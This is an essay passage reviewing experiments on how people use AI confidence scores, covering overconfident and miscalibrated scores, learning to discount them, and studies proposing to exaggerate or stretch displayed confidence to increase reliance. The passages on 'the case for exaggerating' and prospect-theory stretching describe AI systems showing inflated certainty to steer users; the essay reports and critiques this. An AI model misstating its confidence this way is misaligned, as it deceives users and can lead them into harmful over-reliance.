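### Noticing that the score is wrong

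After the practice photos, participants judged whether their AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Of those with the overconfident AI, 26% judged correctly, as did 29% of those with the unconfident one; random guessing would have given 33%. Most thought the confidence was about right, and their trust in the AI did not differ significantly between groups.

They had almost no chance of doing better. An AI that averages 80% confidence should get eight photos in ten right, and this one got seven. Even someone who knew every answer couldn't tell from ten photos whether that was overconfidence or bad luck.

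The second experiment repeated the first but gave participants more help. Before practising, they read a statement that their AI was overconfident, unconfident or well calibrated, and had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds. They learned after each practice photo whether they had been right, and at the end how accurate they and the AI had been. About 75% now described a miscalibrated AI correctly, but because they had just read the answer, this figure reflects their memory more than their ability to detect a wrong score.

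Knowing about the problem did not lead to significantly better decisions:

| What people had read about the AI | Right answers gained | Right answers lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfident | 4.1 | 2.0 | +7.0 points |
| Well calibrated | 5.7 | 2.0 | +12.5 points |
| Overconfident | 4.1 | 1.7 | +8.0 points |

After the warning about overconfidence, people changed 1.7 right answers to wrong ones, down from 3.5. But they also corrected 1.5 fewer wrong answers, which offset most of the improvement. Their trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the predictions were as good as before. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill.

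The wording of the warning may also have led people to overcorrect. Its example was an AI that shows 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Someone who took 20 points off an 80% score would think the suggestion had a 60% chance of being right. That is below the 65% that people scored on these photos without help, so they would have good reason to ignore it. Overcorrection can't explain why people also rejected advice from the unconfident AI, since the same reasoning should have made them trust it more.

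Li and colleagues consider hiding a miscalibrated score but object that users would then lose the benefits of seeing the AI's uncertainty. Their study had no group without a score, so it can't show whether seeing one helped users.

### High confidence in the wrong answer

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, an experiment by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, reports a larger difference. In the experiment, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. They answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% right.

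On eight puzzles the label matched the outcome, with high confidence for a right suggestion or low confidence for a wrong one. On seven it was the opposite, and on the other five the label was medium. Accuracy rose by 20 points when the label matched and by 2 points when it was the opposite.

The researchers call the second set "miscalibrated", but this is a different fault from the one in the city-photo study. A single answer can't show whether a cue is calibrated. If an aid marks 100 answers as 80% likely to be right, and 80 of them are, its confidence is exactly right. The researchers' method would still count the 80 right answers as calibrated and the 20 wrong ones as miscalibrated, and people would appear to do far better with the first kind.

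The labels on the seven "miscalibrated" puzzles also ranked the answers backwards, since every suggestion marked high was wrong and every one marked low was right. Participants couldn't tell the two sets of puzzles apart, because they used one AI for the whole session. If each set had a roughly even mix of high and low labels, suggestions marked high were right a little over half the time across the session, and those marked low a little under half. The labels therefore had almost no resolution overall, as well as poor calibration. The 18-point difference compares labels that ranked the answers correctly with labels that ranked them backwards, so it doesn't measure the harm from overconfidence.

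A second problem is that everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that later studies randomise the order and use probabilistic calibration.

The experiment is more informative about how strongly a label moves people. Fregosi and colleagues report odds, which convert to these shares:

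| AI's label | Kept or chose a wrong answer despite right advice (people who started out wrong) | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice (people who started out right) |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 35% | 32% |
| Medium confidence | 59% | 7% |
| Low confidence | 86% | 12% |

The "low" label led many people to reject advice they should have taken. People who could solve only a quarter of the puzzles themselves would have scored 50% by accepting every suggestion. Yet when they started out wrong and the AI offered the right answer with low confidence, 86% of them still ended up wrong. They seem to have read "low" as a reason to trust themselves, when they should have compared the AI's chance of being right with their own.

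Participants also rated how useful each suggestion was, from 1 to 4. High-confidence suggestions averaged 2.48 and low-confidence ones 1.87. The difference was much smaller between suggestions whose label matched the outcome (2.21) and those whose label didn't (2.09). A developer who relied on such ratings would learn mostly that people like confident advice, and little about whether the labels were accurate.

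### Why people still did better than with no advice

Average accuracy did not fall below what people managed alone in either study, but these averages mix right and wrong advice. In the icing experiment, pilots with inaccurate information stalled far more often than pilots with none. That comparison covers only the approaches on which the information was wrong, so it doesn't contradict the two studies' averages.

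In the city-photo experiment, the AI was wrong on nine of the 30 photos. If people lost right answers only on those nine, wrong advice lowered their accuracy on them by about 23 points with the matched score and 38 with the inflated one. In the icing experiment, wrong information added about 59 stalls per 100 approaches. So wrong advice was worse than no advice in both experiments, and the inflated score increased the harm in the photo experiment.

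The same numbers give a break-even accuracy for the AI. With the matched score, each right suggestion raised accuracy by 27 points and each wrong one lowered it by 23, so the AI would break even if it were right 23 ÷ (23 + 27), or about 46%, of the time. With the inflated score the figure rises to 59%, and with the low score it is 51%. Ten points of overconfidence thus made the AI's advice harder to profit from, but an AI that was right 70% of the time still cleared the bar. (This assumes that people would treat a less accurate AI in the same way.)

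Several features of these studies probably limited the harm from wrong confidence scores. Participants always answered the question themselves first, so they had something to compare with the advice. A pilot following a command display may never form a diagnosis, and most people ask a chatbot before they have worked out an answer. Participants also weren't trying to regain control of an aircraft, and they could think for as long as they liked.

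Errors also had different consequences. A wrong answer affected only one photo or one puzzle, and people had to answer in any case. They had no option to check the advice first, so these experiments miss the main way an inflated confidence score hurts cautious users, which is that they skip a check they needed. In the puzzle study, people were also usually wrong before they saw the advice, so wrong advice could seldom turn a right answer into a wrong one.

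### Learning to discount a wrong score

Participants in the city-photo study got feedback on ten photos at most. With more practice, people can become good at correcting a score that is always wrong in the same way. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched moving dots for one second. An AI then stated which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right and found out at once. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only clue.

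The AI was right half the time. For one group, its confidence scores were centred so that answers scored above 50% were probably right. For others, the scores were shifted up or down, so that this threshold was about 75% or 25%. For the last group, the scores were reversed, so that answers with low scores were probably right.

| Confidence score | Right judgements, first 10 trials | Right judgements, last 10 of 50 trials |
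|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People with the inflated score accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. After 50 trials, they did as well as people with the standard score. The reversed score was much harder to learn to use. People who had it initially did worse than chance, and 44% of them never learned to use it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

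Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with an equation that converts a stated confidence *c* into a perceived chance *v* of being right:

ln(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here *b* is general trust in the AI and *w* is how much weight the person gives to differences in confidence. After each trial, both values shift in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. People began with a *b* of about 0.6, so they read a stated 50% as about 65%. In the group with the inflated score, *b* fell to −1.9 and *w* rose to nearly 3. These people first read a stated 60% as about 70%, but came to read it as about 32%.

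Conditions were close to ideal for learning. The score separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer would have been right 97% of the time, the error was constant, and feedback was immediate. Chatbot users rarely have any of these advantages. Language models' overconfidence also varies a good deal between kinds of question, so someone who has learned how much to discount a chatbot's confidence about recipes may discount it by the wrong amount for tax law.

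### A few confident errors

Errors that come in a burst have a different effect. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) ran a betting game of 60 questions with invented premises, so that nobody could look up the answers. Players saw an AI's answer and confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. They won or lost the bet as soon as the game revealed the truth.

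The AI was normally right 70% of the time. After the tenth question, some players saw a run of wrong answers with confidence scores of 70% to 100%, and then the scores went back to normal. The table shows how players did afterwards, with earnings counted from the nineteenth question on.

| Confident errors in the run | Earned per question | Right judgements, up to question 40 | Right judgements, after question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 |
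|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3¢ | 92% | 92% | 6.8¢ |
| 1 | 4.8¢ | 87% | 88% | 6.4¢ |
| 3 | 5.0¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.9¢ |
| 5 | 4.0¢ | 86% | 90% | 5.3¢ |
| 7 | 3.7¢ | 80% | 86% | 5.5¢ |
| 9 | 2.9¢ | 72% | 84% | 5.8¢ |

A single confident error had no clear effect on players' bets, but three or more lowered them. After five errors, players' ability to tell good answers from bad ones had nearly recovered by the last 20 questions, when they were right 90% of the time, but their bets remained low.

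The game had no group without confidence scores, but a player who knew only that the AI was right 70% of the time could bet the full 10 cents on it every time and average 4 cents a question. Players with scores who had seen no confident errors averaged over a cent more. After five such errors, that advantage was gone, and after nine, players earned well below 4 cents, even though the scores they were now seeing were as informative as before. The comparison is a little unfair to the players with scores, because few people would bet the maximum every time. At an average bet of 6.8 cents, a player without scores would make only 2.7 cents a question.

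Five underconfident right answers lowered players' bets less than five confident errors did, but reduced their earnings nearly as much. In the main experiment, earnings fell from 5.2 cents a question to 4.2 after the underconfident answers and to 4.0 after the confident errors. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, players also bet less on the other subject, and that drop was more than half as large as the drop in the subject with the errors.

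The scores that Dhuliawala and colleagues call calibrated were not calibrated in the usual sense. Right answers had scores between 45% and 85% and wrong ones between 20% and 55%, so an answer marked 60% was always right. The expected calibration error was about 27 points. Yet players who saw only these scores judged 92% of the answers correctly, about as many as the best possible rule would. As in the dot experiment, people coped well with poor calibration when the score had high resolution and they got steady feedback.

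### The case for exaggerating

If people don't use confidence scores as a statistician would, a calibrated score may not lead to the best decisions, so Vodrahalli and colleagues looked for one that does. They used four tasks with two possible answers each: dating a painting, recognising a city, detecting sarcasm in online comments, and guessing someone's income from census data. People moved a slider to show their answer and how sure they were, saw the advice on the same slider, and could then adjust their response.

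In the first round, with roughly calibrated advice, people changed their response only about half the time, and they ended up less accurate than the advice they were getting:

| Task | People alone | People after advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 64% | 76% | 90% |
| Cities | 71% | 77% | 87% |
| Sarcasm | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Income | 70% | 74% | 78% |

On paintings, people would have gained another 14 points by accepting everything. This is plain under-reliance, and a more confident adviser might cure it.

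Vodrahalli and colleagues used these responses to train two small neural networks. One predicts whether a person will react to a piece of advice, and the other predicts how far they will move. With this model of a typical user, the researchers searched for the best way to change the score. They considered changes of the form

log-odds shown = α × log-odds of the real score + β

where log-odds means ln(c ÷ (1 − c)) for a confidence *c*. If α and β are both 1, for example, a score of 70% becomes 86%, and nothing ever appears below 73%. The AI's answer stays the same and so does the ranking of its answers, so the change affects calibration but not resolution. The best fit had a large β, which suggests that people ignore advice unless its confidence is above some minimum.

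The researchers then gave new participants either the original or the exaggerated scores, with 50 people on each task. Accuracy was higher with the exaggerated scores on nearly all the tasks, and the gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was best. When they repeated those two tasks with British participants, the exaggerated scores raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement across the American and British data was statistically significant. In Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, senior researcher James Zou says that an AI that "seems quite confident" can be more useful to people than a calibrated one.

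To see why this works, suppose a person and an AI disagree on a question with two answers, and the AI is right in 60% of such disagreements. The person switches only if the AI's confidence is above 75%. With a calibrated score of 70%, they keep their own answer and are right 40% of the time. Inflating the score to 86% makes them switch, which raises their accuracy to 60%. But for an expert who is right in 70% of such disagreements, the same inflated score lowers accuracy from 70% to 30%.

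So exaggerated confidence helps when the advice is clearly better than the person's own judgment and the person resists it. In simulations, the gain was 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time, 1.9 points at 79% and 0.7 at 75%. A straight line through those results reaches zero at about 72%, close to the 69% that participants averaged on their own.

This also helps explain why the city-photo study reached the opposite conclusion with the same kind of photo. There the AI was right 70% of the time and people 65%. Accepting every suggestion would have added only about five points, while people with the matched score gained 12 by choosing which suggestions to accept. They weren't under-relying on the AI much, so an inflated score had little to correct.

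Part of the benefit may have come from correcting scores and descriptions that understated the advice's accuracy. Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that the advice was right about 80% of the time, but for paintings it was right 90% of the time. The advice was also the average of earlier participants' answers, and such averages are often underconfident. Telling people the true accuracy for each task might have achieved some of the same improvement honestly.

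### Adjusting for how people weigh probabilities

A second argument for changing the numbers starts from prospect theory, the account of risky choices that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed. In that theory, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, use its standard formula for the weight of a probability *p*:

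w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, a value that an international survey found for Americans, people weigh a stated 90% as if it were about 79%, and a stated 10% as if it were about 17%. To make people act on 79%, the display should show 90%. The researchers first calibrate the model, then use an approximate inverse of the formula to stretch its probabilities towards 0 and 100%.

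They tested this on rain forecasts with 150 participants and on loan applications with 175. Each participant saw 20 cases. In the rain task, participants saw only the forecast and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, participants read about the borrower, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, and could revise that rating after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Different groups saw the original probabilities, calibrated ones, or stretched versions of either, and one group saw stretched probabilities with outcomes chosen at random.

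Calibration alone reduced the model's expected calibration error from about 9 points to 1 for rain and from 6 to 1 for loans, but people's ratings followed the calibrated probabilities no more closely than the original ones. With 30 to 35 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest effect, but errors of this size evidently don't change behaviour much. Ratings followed the probabilities significantly more closely when these were both calibrated and stretched, in every comparison except the one with stretched but uncalibrated loan predictions. Reported trust was about the same for every version except the random one.

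The study measured the correlation between the probability shown and people's ratings, not the quality of their decisions. That correlation can rise even if nobody understands the forecast any better. If people's ratings are somewhat erratic, widely spread probabilities will correlate with them better than probabilities bunched in the middle. The group with random outcomes doesn't rule this out, because those people saw similarly stretched numbers but quickly had reason to ignore them.

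Another difficulty is that the weights in prospect theory describe choices, not beliefs. A person may know that 90% means nine times in ten and still be reluctant to act on it. Showing that person 97% would change the action by giving them a false belief. People also don't always read numbers the way the correction assumes. Li and Steyvers estimate that their participants began by reading a stated 90% as about 89%, so a stretched score would have misled them from the first trial.

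### What an inflated score costs

Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead the user. They present the work as a reason to study how people use advice and say the method is not ready for practical use. A defender could argue that a score is only a means of communication, so if people hear "70%" as less than it is, a higher number gives them a truer picture. This defence depends on knowing how each user reads the number. Someone who takes the higher number at face value, or copies it into a report for someone else, ends up with a false statement.

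A company may also have its own reasons to want people to follow its product's advice, and outsiders can't tell whether it inflated a score to help users or to sell something. Li and colleagues warn that adjusting confidence to suit users' trust could lead users to make choices that harm them, and ask whether regulators should forbid it.

Exaggeration also increases over-reliance, because it makes the AI's errors look as certain as its right answers. In the puzzle experiment, about a third of the people who had started with the right answer gave it up when wrong advice came with high confidence. Fregosi and colleagues accept that exaggeration may be a useful nudge in simple settings but expect it to do harm where the stakes are high or the task is demanding. The harm can also outlast a single decision. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people's self-confidence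 moves towards the confidence the AI expresses, so an inflated score may leave them too sure of their own judgement.

The benefit may not last. Participants in the exaggeration experiment got no feedback on individual questions, so they never saw a confident answer turn out wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues cite this lack of feedback to explain why their results don't contradict the experiment. With feedback, people would learn to discount the inflated scores, as they did in the dot experiment, or they would lose trust more generally and start to reject good advice. If they discounted the scores, the developer would have to exaggerate further to get the same effect.

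Explanations can also reduce under-reliance. In the question-answering teams that *AI, Take the Wheel* describes, the AI's confidence poorly predicted whether people switched to its answer, but explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Such evidence gives people a reason to accept good advice, and they can check it.

Under-reliance may also be less of a problem among chatbot users. Sun and colleagues' participants, for example, already relied heavily on a language model's answer without a confidence number. Exaggerating confidence worked for people who ignored half of what a better-informed adviser told them, on questions where mistakes had minor consequences and nobody could check the answers.
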